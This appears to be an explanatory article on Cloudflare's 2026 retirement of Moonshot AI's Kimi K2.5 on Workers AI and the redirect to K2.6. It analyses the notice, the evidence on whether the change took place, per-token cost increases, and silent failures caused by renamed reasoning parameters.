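# Cloudflare's retirement of Kimi K2.5 on Workers AI and the redirect to Kimi K2.6

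## What are Workers AI, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6?

Workers AI is a service from the American company Cloudflare that lets software developers use AI models on Cloudflare's worldwide network of servers instead of running them on their own machines. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 are large language models, systems that generate text and computer code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cloudflare began offering K2.5 on 19 March 2026 and K2.6 on 20 April. On 8 May it announced that it would stop offering K2.5 on 30 May and would then redirect requests for K2.5 to K2.6, which costs more.

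A hosted model runs on somebody else's hardware. The customer's program sends text over the network, and the host runs the model on that text and sends back the result. Cloudflare describes Workers AI as "serverless", which means the customer doesn't rent a particular machine and pays only for what the program uses. The catalogue has more than 50 models, for tasks ranging from generating text to classifying images.

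For most of the service's history, those models were small. When Cloudflare launched Workers AI, its only text generator was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers set during a model's training. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion, roughly 140 times as many.

People rent access to K2.5 because running it takes more hardware than a developer with a few hundred requests a day would buy. In *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov put its weights at about 560 GB. An H100, a common data-centre GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), has about 80 GB of memory, and all the weights must be in GPU memory before the model can answer anything. The weights would fill seven H100s, leaving no memory for requests, so the minimum is eight. Infire, Cloudflare's own engine for running models, fits K2.5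 onto eight with a bit more than 30 GiB to spare.

### From a program to a GPU and back

A program that answers customers' questions can send each question to Kimi K2.5 by calling Cloudflare's `env.AI.run()` function. The first parameter is the model ID, `@cf/moonshotai/kimi-k2.5`, and the second contains the question. A program that runs outside Cloudflare's network can send the same request over the web, with an access token that identifies the account to charge. Cloudflare also provides an OpenAI-compatible endpoint for programs already written to use OpenAI's interface.

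The model ID is a short piece of text that somebody puts in a program's code, and it stays there until somebody edits it. Most of the problems a retirement can cause start because the code still contains the old ID.

Before a model can process the question, software splits it into tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. Hosts bill for input tokens, which are everything the program sends, and output tokens, which are everything the model generates.

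Cloudflare's load balancer estimates how many tokens each server is handling and tries to distribute requests evenly. Chen and colleagues describe two stages of processing. In the first, prefill, one server processes all the input tokens and stores the intermediate results in the KV cache. In the second, decode, another server retrieves those results and generates the output. Cloudflare separates the stages because prefill strains a GPU's computing power while decode strains its memory, and each stage delays the other when they share a machine. With separate servers, the 90th-percentile time per output token fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. The load balancer adds metadata, including the number of cached tokens, before the reply goes back to the program.

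Cloudflare charges less for cached input tokens, which are tokens whose processing the host reuses from an earlier request. They matter a great deal for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in steps and calls tools between them, for example to search files or run tests. At every step, the program resends the instructions, the tool descriptions, and everything that has happened so far. Usually only the last few lines are new, so the host keeps the results of earlier prefill work and processes only the new part.

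Stored results can be reused only if the request reaches machines that can access them. Programs can make this more likely by sending a session label in the `x-session-affinity` header. When Cloudflare's heaviest internal users adopted the header, the share of input tokens that came from the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

Agent traffic can involve far more input than output, as Cloudflare's own usage shows. *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia) reports 51.47 billion input tokens and 361 million output tokens on Workers AI in 30 days, a ratio of about 143 to 1. These totals cover every model that staff used on the service, so the ratio for Kimi alone could differ. But for work of this kind, input, cached and uncached, will make up a large part of the bill.

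### Moonshot AI and its models

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in March 2023. Kimi is the name of both its chatbot and its models. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), K2 came out in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters, K2 Thinking added reasoning in November, and K2.5 was the first K2 model to accept images. According to Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2.5*, the company made K2.5 by training K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Moonshot designed the model for agents, and K2.5 can divide a large job among up to 100 sub-agents that work in parallel.

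Most accounts date the release of Kimi K2.5 to 27 January 2026, although the chip maker NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists 26 January. Moonshot was then raising money at a valuation of $4.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model first among open-weight models in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), with only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead overall.

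An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run it under the terms of its licence. Moonshot and Cloudflare both say "open-source", using the term more loosely than some people would accept. The European Open Source AI Index is a public database on the openness of AI models. According to its entry *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot put the weights on the sharing site Hugging Face under a modified MIT licence, but its code repository for the model contains no training code. Without that code, outsiders cannot rebuild K2.5 from scratch.

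K2.5's weights are public, so customers can still use the model after Cloudflare retires it. A customer who depends on that exact model can look for another host, or run it privately if they have eight H100s.

Both Kimi models have a trillion parameters, but they use a design called mixture-of-experts to reduce computation by using only some of those parameters for each token. Most layers contain many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects, and the division of labour among them develops during training. According to NVIDIA, K2.5 has 61 layers, one of them an ordinary dense layer, and 384 experts, of which the router selects 8 for each token, plus 1 shared expert. In total, about 32 billion parameters, or 3.2% of the trillion, are used to process any one token.

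This saves computation but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. K2.5's arithmetic per token is closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, but it needs the memory of a 1-trillion-parameter model, even to answer a one-line question.

### The two launches on Workers AI

Cloudflare added Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to Workers AI 51 days after the model became public. *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 now available on Workers AI*, Cloudflare's announcement of 19 March 2026, presented it as the first "frontier-scale" open model on the service, meaning roughly one in the same class as the leading laboratories' own. Customers could send it up to 256,000 tokens at a time, enough for a long agent session or a fair-sized codebase. *Powering the agents*, the longer launch post by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, explained that Workers AI had kept to smaller models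 partly because open language models had long been far behind the best closed ones. The post said K2.5 changed that, though Cloudflare had to rework its software to serve such a large model.

They also reported that Cloudflare's engineers were already using K2.5 as a "daily driver" for programming in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and that the company had built it into its automated code review, including a public reviewer called Bonk. Cloudflare also used K2.5 in an agent that checked its code for security flaws. This agent processed more than 7 billion tokens a day and had caught over 15 confirmed issues in a single codebase. Chen and colleagues estimated with "rough math" that the same work would have cost $2.4 million a year on a mid-priced proprietary model, and that using K2.5 on Workers AI cut that by 77%.

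These figures come from a launch post by Cloudflare, which sells the service. In a later post, from April, Thakur and colleagues at Cloudflare found that Workers AI handled about 9% of the company's internal AI requests in a month. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handled the other 91%, including most of the complex coding work. Some engineers may well have used K2.5 every day, but it was not the main model for most of them.

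Thakur and colleagues repeat the figure of 7 billion tokens a day for the security agent, which would come to 210 billion over 30 days. Yet their 30-day total for everything Cloudflare ran on Workers AI is 51.83 billion. Perhaps the total excludes the agent, or perhaps the agent ran at that rate only on some days. They do not explain the gap, so it is safer to treat the $2.4 million as an illustration than as a measured saving.

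Each proposed change to Cloudflare's code can go to up to seven specialised AI reviewers, and a coordinator merges their findings. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 coordinate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex look for security holes and faulty logic. K2.5 does the light, text-heavy work of reviewing documentation, release matters and the files coding agents read to learn how a repository is organised. Thakur and colleagues report that Workers AI carried about 15% of the review system's traffic, most of it documentation review.

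The reviewer looks up which models to use in a central configuration each time it runs, so Cloudflare can replace a model without changing the tool's code. A customer who wrote `@cf/moonshotai/kimi-k2.5` directly into a program would have to edit that program to choose another model.

K2.6 reached Workers AI on 20 April, 32 days after K2.5. Cloudflare's account of the code reviewer, published the same day, still included K2.5. Unlike K2.5, K2.6 was available on Workers AI the day Moonshot released it. Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026) announced "Day 0 support" in partnership with Moonshot, and SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) has the same date. Both models have 1 trillion parameters in total, with 32 billion active per token. K2.6 has its own model ID, `@cf/moonshotai/kimi-k2.6`,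 so its arrival did not affect programs that named K2.5.

### Who would meet the redirect

*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026), Cloudflare's announcement of 8 May, uses "deprecated" to refer to the day on which Cloudflare would stop offering the model. Programmers usually deprecate a feature by warning people not to use it while it still works, and remove it later. "Retirement", meaning the end of a model's service at a given host, is a clearer term for what Cloudflare announced.

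The other word, "aliased", means that one model answers requests that name another. The customer's program still sends the ID for K2.5, and Cloudflare passes the request to K2.6. Without an alias, a host that had removed a model would have to refuse the request, so the developer would quickly find out instead of having the program keep running on a different model.

Developers who chose K2.5 had some reason to watch for news about it, but others used the model without choosing it because Cloudflare had made it the default in a starter template. The template accompanies the Agents SDK, Cloudflare's software library for building agents. According to Cloudflare's instructions, running `npm create cloudflare@latest -- --template cloudflare/agents-starter` creates a working project from the template. Chen and colleagues mention near the end of their post that the template's default model was K2.5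 from 19 March. Anyone who ran the command in the following weeks and kept the default had a program that depended on K2.5, possibly without ever having read the name.

A project made from a template is a copy, so later changes to the template do not affect it. Agents built with the library go dormant when idle and wake on demand. Cloudflare advertises that they cost nothing while inactive, which gives their owners little reason to delete them. An agent built in April and then forgotten could have woken in June and requested a model that Cloudflare planned to have retired by then.

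## What did Cloudflare announce, and was it carried out?

Cloudflare probably retired Kimi K2.5 and redirected its requests to K2.6, but there is much clearer evidence that it planned to do so than that it did. The company seems never to have confirmed the change publicly, and its pricing page still listed K2.5 in late August.

### The notice of 8 May

Cloudflare published the notice in its changelog, the running list of product updates in its developer documentation. The company postponed K2.5's retirement from 10 May to 30 May. The redirect to K2.6, "which has a higher price", would start automatically on the same day. Cloudflare asked customers to check before then that K2.6's price and capabilities suited them.

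Customers who were happy with K2.6 could change the model ID immediately. They would pay the higher price a few weeks early, but could return to K2.5 if they found problems. Other customers could use the time to find a different model. Cloudflare asked everyone to remove the listed IDs from their apps, though the alias would redirect any remaining K2.5 requests to K2.6.

Cloudflare's May notice mentioned only one specific difference between the two models, which was price. When Cloudflare launched K2.6 in April, it had also listed two interface changes for people moving from K2.5, both related to the model's reasoning. The notice did not repeat them, so a developer who read only the notice would have known to expect a higher bill but not that some code might need editing.

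| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 30 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 March | Cloudflare adds K2.5 to Workers AI | 72 |
| 20 April | Cloudflare adds K2.6 | 40 |
| 8 May | Date of the notice | 22 |
| 10 May | Original retirement date for K2.5 | 20 |
| 30 May | New retirement date and start of the redirect | 0 |

K2.5 would have been on the service for 72 days by the new date. Customers could call both models for the last 40 of those days, whereas the original date would have given them 20. Forty days is enough time to run the same prompts through both models and compare the answers.

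The notice came out on a Friday and 10 May was a Sunday, so without the extension, a team that first heard of the plan from the notice would have had only the rest of that working day to deal with it. The extension added three working weeks, minus a US public holiday.

### Where the date of 10 May came from

Cloudflare wrote that it had "originally stated" the earlier date, but no public copy of that statement has surfaced. Cloudflare's *Changelog* for Workers AI has no entry between K2.6's launch on 20 April and the notice of 8 May. The launch announcement has advice for people moving from K2.5 but doesn't mention that K2.5 would be retired.

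Cloudflare may have emailed the customers who used K2.5, or put a warning on the model's page. The notice may also have originally given 10 May before Cloudflare edited it. The entry has a publication date but no edit history, so the wording alone can't rule this out.

Customers had 22 days' warning only if they first read about the plan on 8 May, in its present form. Anyone who got an email in April had longer. If Cloudflare edited the notice after publishing it, customers first saw a deadline two days away and learned of the extension some time after 8 May.

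Cloudflare gave no reason for the extension. It said it was retiring the whole batch "to make room for newer releases", which doesn't explain why K2.5 got another 20 days. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that customers complained or that Cloudflare wanted a single date for everything on the list, since the other models were also due to be retired on 30 May.

### The other 17 entries

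Cloudflare called the batch "eighteen older models", an odd description of K2.5, which had been on Workers AI for 50 days and public for a little over three months. The next newest model on the list, Google's Gemma 3 12B, came out in March 2025. K2.5 also had roughly seven times as many parameters as all the others combined.

Eight of the 18 model IDs are for Meta's Llama models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Some of these models have more than one ID because Cloudflare gave separate IDs to copies with different weight formats, marked by endings such as `-awq` and `-int8`. The 18 IDs cover 14 distinct models.

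The remaining chat models are two versions of Mistral 7B, a Mistral derivative called Hermes 2 Pro, Google's Gemma 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and Microsoft's Phi-2. There are also specialised models for writing database queries (SQLCoder), describing images (UForm-Gen2) and summarising news articles (BART-large-CNN).

K2.5 is the only entry with a named successor, which Cloudflare showed with an arrow pointing to K2.6. For everything else Cloudflare offered three general recommendations:

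- GLM-4.7-Flash, a fast multilingual model from the Chinese company Z.ai
- Google's Gemma 4 26B, an efficient model that can also read images
- K2.6, for agents and coding

Cloudflare did not match these to particular models on the list. A customer using SQLCoder, for instance, would have had to find out which of the three wrote acceptable database queries, or look elsewhere in the catalogue.

Cloudflare also didn't explain what would happen after 30 May to requests for the other 17 models. An error seems most likely, because the company promised an alias only for K2.5.

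One entry on the May 2026 list makes even this less certain. In June 2024 Cloudflare announced that it would retire `@cf/meta/llama-2-7b-chat-int8` at the end of that month and answer its requests with a Llama 3 model, yet both IDs are on the list. Either Cloudflare never retired the Llama 2 model, or the old ID kept working as an alias for almost two years. Cloudflare gave a start date for the K2.5 alias but no end date.

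Cloudflare planned to keep variants with names ending in `-fast` or `-lora`. It has tuned the `-fast` variants for speed, and the `-lora` variants accept LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customers train to adapt a model to their own work. For example, Cloudflare planned to retire `@cf/meta/llama-3.1-8b-instruct` but keep `@cf/meta/llama-3.1-8b-instruct-fast`.

Cloudflare added that it might retire LoRA models later, but would first offer new ones and give customers time to train new adapters. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained on, so a redirect like the one for K2.5 would not help those customers much.

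The notice also leaves out a second Kimi K2.5 listing, `moonshotai/kimi-k2.5`, without the `@cf/` prefix, which had its own page in Cloudflare's documentation in April. The page is labeled "Proxied", which suggests that Cloudflare passed these requests to an outside provider instead of running the model on its own GPUs. It gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, half of what the model on Workers AI accepted. The redirect should not have affected programs that used this ID, since it was not on the list. It is unclear whether Cloudflare kept offering it after May.

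### What happened after 30 May

The next entry in Cloudflare's Workers AI changelog, from 12 June, announces Kimi K2.7 Code, a version of the model specialised for programming. The one after that, from 16 June, announces another model. In November the changelog, with *GLM-5.2 now available on Workers AI* as its top entry, still described the redirect in the future tense. This is weak evidence about whether the redirect happened, because companies rarely change the tense of old announcements and Cloudflare had added nothing to the changelog since June.

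By October, Cloudflare had added fourteen entries to its fuller feed of Workers AI announcements since the notice of 8 May. The newest was *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper*. None of them confirms, postpones or cancels the retirement of K2.5.

Cloudflare's changelog has no follow-up to its 2024 and 2025 retirements either, so the lack of a confirmation is normal. The lack of a second postponement notice is a bit more informative, because Cloudflare told customers when it changed the date the first time and would probably have done so again.

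The main evidence that the retirement did not go ahead as planned is Cloudflare's *Pricing*, last updated on 24 August, which still listed K2.5 at its old rate of $0.60 per million input tokens 86 days after the planned date. Someone had clearly edited the page that month, because it also listed prices for two DeepSeek models with the dates 31 July and 13 August in their names.

But the price list is documentation, and other software routes requests to models. An employee can add a row for a new model without checking whether the old rows still apply. Seven other models from the retirement list also kept their rows in August, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. It seems more likely that nobody had cleaned up the table than that Cloudflare was still serving all eight models, which would mean that much of the announced refresh hadn't happened.

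The best indirect evidence that Cloudflare had retired K2.5 is a note further up the same page. It listed five models that customers could use only with a paid billing method, including K2.6 and K2.7 Code but not K2.5. When Cloudflare introduced the restriction, it said it was limiting free access to "a few resource-intensive models" to save capacity for everyone else. K2.5 has as many parameters as K2.6, so leaving it open to free accounts would have defeated that purpose if Cloudflare had still been running it separately. However, K2.5's omission from the list could also be a mistake.

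The restriction also makes it unclear how the redirect treats free accounts, which get an error with instructions to upgrade when they request a restricted model. If Cloudflare checks the account after swapping K2.5 for K2.6, a free customer whose program still requests K2.5 would get this error instead of an answer. If it checks before the swap, that customer could use K2.6 without paying. Cloudflare hasn't explained which it does.

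Pingoru, a service that tracks outages at other companies, offers some evidence, but it doesn't settle whether Cloudflare carried out the redirect. Its *Cloudflare incident* (2026) reports that some models on Workers AI had degraded availability on 16 June, and that Cloudflare named K2.6 and K2.7 Code as affected. K2.5 may be missing from that list because it no longer ran separately, or because it was running on its own machines and had no trouble that day.

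The other source is a directory of AI models from the training company Enterprise DNA, which takes its entries from a public catalogue called models.dev. According to Enterprise DNA, the Workers AI version of K2.5 was last in that catalogue on 13 July, 44 days after the planned retirement. The entry could have disappeared because K2.5 had stopped working, or because someone had belatedly updated the catalogue to reflect the notice of 8 May. Enterprise DNA warns that no source confirms the retirement. Its listing does show that K2.5 remained available elsewhere, with prices in November from five other hosts, including Amazon Bedrock.

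None of this shows what customers paid for redirected requests. Cloudflare's warning about the higher price strongly suggests that it meant to charge the K2.6 rate, and customers had good reason to expect that. But the row in the August price list could mean that Cloudflare charged by the ID in the request, so that customers paid K2.5's price for K2.6's answers. The row could also just be out of date.

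Cloudflare bills Workers AI in units called Neurons and shows each account's usage on a dashboard. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 use Neurons at different rates, so a customer could have found out in a few minutes which rate applied to the old ID by sending it a prompt of known length and checking the charge. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test.

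## How much more does the same work cost on Kimi K2.6?

The same work costs between 33% and 60% more on Kimi K2.6 than on K2.5 if both models use the same number of tokens. The increase for agents is usually near the top of that range, because most of their bill is for input. For customers who use only a little more than Cloudflare's free allowance, the usage charge could more than double.

These figures assume that Cloudflare charged redirected requests at K2.6's rate. The prices no longer apply, because Cloudflare later retired K2.6 as well. Releasebot's *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes*, a feed of Cloudflare's announcements, includes a 5 November notice that K2.6 would stop responding on 20 November.

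| Price per million tokens | K2.5 | K2.6 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | $0.60 | $0.95 | 58% |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.16 | 60% |
| Output | $3.00 | $4.00 | 33% |

The prices come from Cloudflare's August price list, which still listed K2.5. Intelligibberish's *Cloudflare Enters the Big Model Game* (2026) gives the same input and output prices for K2.5 in March, so Cloudflare doesn't seem to have changed them after launch.

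### An agent's step and a long answer

Suppose a program sends I input tokens, a share c of them cached, and gets back O output tokens. The request costs:

cost = [I × (1 − c) × input price + I × c × cached price + O × output price] ÷ 1,000,000

A single step of a coding agent might involve 100,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens.

| Part of the step | Tokens | K2.5 | K2.6 |
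| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 20,000 | $0.0120 | $0.0190 |
| Cached input | 80,000 | $0.0080 | $0.0128 |
| Output | 1,000 | $0.0030 | $0.0040 |
| Total | 101,000 | $0.0230 | $0.0358 |

That is a rise of 56%. The increase is smaller for jobs that are mostly output. If a customer sends a 1,000-token prompt with nothing cached and gets back a 10,000-token report, the cost goes from $0.0306 to about $0.0410, or 34% more.

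Caching has a large effect on the bill, though it barely affects the percentage increase. With only 60% of the input cached, the agent's step would cost $0.0330 on K2.5, slightly less than the $0.0358 it costs on K2.6 with 80% cached. Cloudflare's heaviest internal users raised their cached share from 60% to 80% by adding the session header. A customer who hadn't yet added it could have offset most of the price rise with that one line of code, though the header would have saved them money on K2.5 too.

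Cloudflare's two other recommended replacements were much cheaper. At the August prices, the same step would cost about $0.0103 on Gemma 4 26B and $0.0064 on GLM-4.7-Flash, even though Cloudflare listed no discount for cached input on either. Both models are far smaller, so the saving is only useful if they can handle the task.

### Could K2.6 make up for its price by using fewer tokens?

For a job that is nearly all output, K2.6 would cost the same as K2.5 if it generated 25% fewer tokens. Shorter answers would not be enough for the agent, because the input alone for each step costs $0.0318 on K2.6, more than the whole step costs on K2.5. To match K2.5's cost, K2.6 would have to finish the task in fewer steps.

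How many fewer steps K2.6 would need to match K2.5's cost depends on how the session grows. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and generates 500 tokens of output, and everything from earlier steps comes from the cache, fifty steps would cost $0.38 on K2.5 and about $0.59 on K2.6. K2.6 would break even if it finished in 38 steps, which is 24% fewer. The required cut is smaller than the price rise might suggest because the steps saved are the last ones, which cost the most because they resend the most history.

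*Kimi K2.6 Pricing* (Super Jarvis, 2026) argues that K2.6 could also save money through fewer retries and less human cleanup, perhaps enough to make it the cheaper model overall, but gives no measurements. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and the customer retries until the agent succeeds, K2.6's success rate must be 1.56 times K2.5's to offset the 56% price rise on model charges alone. That is impossible if K2.5 already succeeds more than about 64% of the time.

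But the difference in the 50-step example is only 21 cents, so K2.6 is cheaper overall if it saves a programmer even a few minutes of repairs.

In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that K2.6 used about 160 million reasoning tokens (those a model generates while working towards an answer) on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 190 million and GPT-5.4 about 110 million. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put K2.6's total output on the index at about 166 million tokens.

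At Cloudflare's prices, 166 million output tokens cost $664 on K2.6. K2.5's output would have cost more only if it had used over 221 million tokens on the same tests. Determining which model was cheaper would require a K2.5 result from the same version of the index.

K2.6's successor, K2.7 Code, needs 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6, according to Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026). Its input and output prices are the same as K2.6's, but cached input costs $0.19 per million tokens instead of $0.16. Even if the 30% reduction applied to all the output in the agent's step, the step would cost $0.0370, slightly more than on K2.6, because the extra charge for 80,000 cached tokens is larger than the saving on 300 output tokens.

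### Neurons and the free allowance

Cloudflare bills in Neurons, which cost $0.011 per 1,000. A million output tokens use 272,727 Neurons on K2.5 and 363,636 on K2.6. Every account gets 10,000 free Neurons a day, worth 11 cents, and the allowance resets at midnight UTC.

If used only for output, the allowance covers about 36,700 tokens a day on K2.5 and 27,500 on K2.6. The example agent step uses about 2,090 Neurons on K2.5 and 3,250 on K2.6, so the allowance covers only four complete steps a day on K2.5 and three on K2.6.

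Customers on the Workers Paid plan, which starts at $5 a month, also get the free Neuron allowance and pay only for usage above it. This makes the percentage increase larger for small customers. Ten of these steps a day cost $0.23 on K2.5, or $0.12 after the allowance. On K2.6 they cost $0.358, or about $0.25 after the allowance. The monthly usage charge would more than double, from $3.60 to $7.44, though the increase is less than $4. For a company that spends thousands of dollars a month, the allowance makes no noticeable difference.

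### Does K2.6 need more computing power?

Cloudflare describes Neurons as "representing the GPU compute needed to perform your request". Taken literally, this means K2.6 needs 58% more computing power than K2.5 to read a new token and 33% more to write one. That is hard to believe, because the two models are the same size and use the same number of parameters per token.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measures how fast and cheaply different GPUs run AI models. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* treats all three Kimi models as a single configuration. That would be an odd choice if their hardware needs differed by a third or more, though it doesn't prove that they cost Cloudflare the same to run.

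Cloudflare seems to have started from a price in dollars when it set the Neuron rates. K2.5's rate of 54,545 Neurons per million input tokens is $0.60 divided by the price of a Neuron, and the other Kimi rates also convert to whole cents. If Cloudflare had measured GPU use and then worked out the price, every price would be unlikely to come out so neatly.

All six dollar prices are the same as Moonshot's own, which Super Jarvis copied from Moonshot's pricing pages on 21 April. Super Jarvis is a secondhand source, but Artificial Analysis also gives $4 per million output tokens as Moonshot's price for K2.6. The best explanation for the increase is therefore that Moonshot charged more for its newer model and Cloudflare matched it. Cloudflare hasn't said whether it simply charged the going rate or whether its partnership with Moonshot included terms on price.

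Cloudflare probably had room to charge less. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* estimates that running K2.6 on B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip than the H100, costs $0.14 to $0.21 per million tokens when each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Without caching, Cloudflare's customers would pay about $1.29 per million tokens for the same mix on K2.6, compared with $0.87 on K2.5.

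The gap between $1.29 and $0.21 is not all profit. The estimate assumes that each GPU handles 3,449 tokens every second, but a host has to keep spare machines for busy periods and pay for its network and staff. Cloudflare may also use different chips. Even so, the estimate makes it unlikely that GPU costs forced Cloudflare to charge more for K2.6.

### Cloudflare's security agent at the new price

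Chen and colleagues estimated a 77% saving for Cloudflare's security agent, which would have cut its yearly cost from $2.4 million on a proprietary model to about $552,000 on K2.5.

Chen and colleagues did not say whether they used list prices or Cloudflare's own costs, which could be lower. The numbers fit list prices well. The agent's 7 billion tokens a day come to about 2.56 trillion a year, so $552,000 is about $0.22 per million tokens. With the 143-to-1 ratio of input to output in Cloudflare's internal use, a customer would pay $0.22 per million if about 81% of the input was cached, close to the 80% that Cloudflare's heaviest users reached. This could be a coincidence, but it makes list prices a reasonable assumption.

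At K2.6's prices, the same mix of tokens would cost about $864,000 a year, or $312,000 more. The saving over the proprietary model would fall from 77% to 64%. With a different mix, the saving could range from 63%, for an agent that mostly rereads cached input, to 69%, for one that mostly writes. These savings assume that the proprietary model's price stayed the same and that K2.6 uses as many tokens as K2.5.

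### The end of free access to K2.6

Later that summer, Cloudflare restricted K2.6 to paying customers, which was a bigger problem for free users of K2.5 than the smaller allowance. The announcement follows an entry dated 21 July in Cloudflare's changelog, and the price list of 24 August already includes the rule, so it took effect between 52 and 86 days after 30 May.

Until then, free customers whose K2.5 requests were redirected to K2.6 could have continued without paying, though with about a quarter fewer output tokens a day. Afterwards, requests to K2.6 from free accounts failed with a 403 (access refused) error. The 8 May notice had warned of a higher price, but customers who stayed within the free allowance could reasonably have concluded that they would still pay nothing.

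A program could easily mishandle the new error. When an account uses up its free Neurons, it gets a 429 error with internal code 3036, according to Cloudflare's *Errors*, and the program can wait until midnight UTC and try again. Waiting doesn't help with the new error, internal code 5035, which means the model needs a paid plan.

By late August, customers could also pay with prepaid credits from AI Gateway, Cloudflare's service for managing requests to AI models. Paying with credits raised the limit for large models from 20 requests a minute to 50. Someone who ran the example step three times a day would use about $3.22 of credit a month at list prices. On the $5 plan, the same usage would fit within the free allowance, so they would pay only the subscription.

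Customers who didn't want to pay could switch to a smaller model such as Gemma 4 26B, which was not on the restricted list. The free allowance covered about 367,000 of its output tokens a day, ten times as many as on K2.5.

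## What can break when Kimi K2.6 answers a request meant for K2.5?

The most worrying failures produce no error message. Cloudflare renamed two parts of the interface for K2.6 and never explained whether the alias translates the old names. If it doesn't, a redirected program could keep getting replies that are marked successful but arrive late or contain no answer. Even if the interface were identical, a prompt tuned on K2.5 could work less well on K2.6.

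With an alias, the customer's code doesn't need to change. The program still sends `@cf/moonshotai/kimi-k2.5` to the same endpoint with the same access token, and still gets a reply with a success status. Like K2.5, K2.6 accepts images and tool definitions. Its limit of 262,144 tokens is at least as high as K2.5's, so a request that fitted K2.5 should fit K2.6. But a success status only means that the host processed the request, and the answer can still be wrong, in the wrong format, or missing.

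### The two renamed parts

Cloudflare listed both changes when it launched K2.6 in April.

| Purpose | Name on K2.5 | Name on K2.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns reasoning on or off | `chat_template_kwargs.enable_thinking` | `chat_template_kwargs.thinking` |
| Holds the reasoning content in the reply | `reasoning_content` | `reasoning` |

The `chat_template_kwargs` settings go to the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into a single text for the model to process. A program turns reasoning off by setting the switch to `false`.

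These names depend more on the host and its software than on the model. Baseten, another host, uses `enable_thinking` for both K2.5 and K2.6. In *Module 1*, a training exercise that runs K2.5 on a different server, the model's reasoning already appears in `reasoning`. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, also renamed `reasoning_content` to `reasoning` and still supports the old name for now, according to its *Reasoning Outputs* page. Cloudflare could have kept the old names for K2.6 or accepted both old and new.

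### A program that turns reasoning off

Suppose a program sorts support emails into "billing", "technical" and "other". The task is easy, so its developer set `enable_thinking` to `false` and limited the output to 300 tokens. The program reads the label from the reply's `content` field. It also checks `reasoning_content` and warns the developer if that field contains any text, which would mean reasoning was on.

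K2.5 answers a 500-token email with a label of about 5 tokens. If the alias translates both names, Cloudflare changes `enable_thinking` to `thinking` before the request reaches K2.6, which also returns a label without reasoning.

If the alias translates neither name, K2.6 receives a switch it doesn't use. Cloudflare might reject the request, but chat templates usually ignore settings they don't recognise, so it would probably go through. K2.6 would then reason about the email, because it reasons by default on Moonshot AI's service. Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi K2 Thinking Model* explains that reasoning and answer share one output limit, and recommends setting it to at least 16,000 tokens. If Cloudflare applies the limit the same way, K2.6 could easily spend all 300 tokens on reasoning and stop before writing the label.

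| | K2.5 | K2.6, names translated | K2.6, names not translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Success | Success | Probably success |
| `content` | Label | Label | Probably empty |
| `reasoning_content` | Empty | Empty | Missing |
| `reasoning` | Missing | Not needed | Unfinished reasoning |
| Output tokens | About 5 | About 5 | Up to 300 |

In the last case, one renamed part causes the failure. The developer gets no warning because the other renamed part is the reasoning field, and the program still looks for the old one. If the program files unlabelled emails under "other", they could pile up there until somebody in billing notices that emails have stopped arriving. Each email would also cost about five times as much as on K2.5, a far larger increase than the price rise would cause if token use stayed the same.

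A very similar problem had already occurred on Workers AI. Cloudflare's `workers-ai-provider` library, which connects its models to a popular toolkit for AI programs, put the reasoning settings in the wrong part of each request, so they had no effect. Library contributor threepointone (2026) reported in *fix(workers-ai-provider): forward reasoning_effort and chat_template_kwargs* that models including K2.5 and K2.6 used their whole output allowance on reasoning and returned no visible answer. The fix went in on 23 April, three days after K2.6's launch.

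For an agent, the renamed field may matter more than the switch. Moonshot tells developers to send K2.6's earlier reasoning back with each new step when the model uses tools. An agent that copies only `reasoning_content` would find nothing to copy. carsonfarmer's *fix(openaicompat): parse "reasoning" field and include reasoning_content on tool call messages* reports that some providers, including Kimi's, reject conversations missing this reasoning with an error. It also describes a client library that looked only for `reasoning_content` and silently dropped all the reasoning that arrived under the other name.

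If the host doesn't reject the conversation, K2.6 would continue without its earlier reasoning. The agent could then repeat work or change its plan halfway through without anyone seeing an error.

### Did the alias translate the old names?

The public evidence doesn't show how the alias treats old settings. Cloudflare didn't explain this in its May notice. The Workers AI changelog repeats the two interface changes under K2.6's launch and has no later entry about them.

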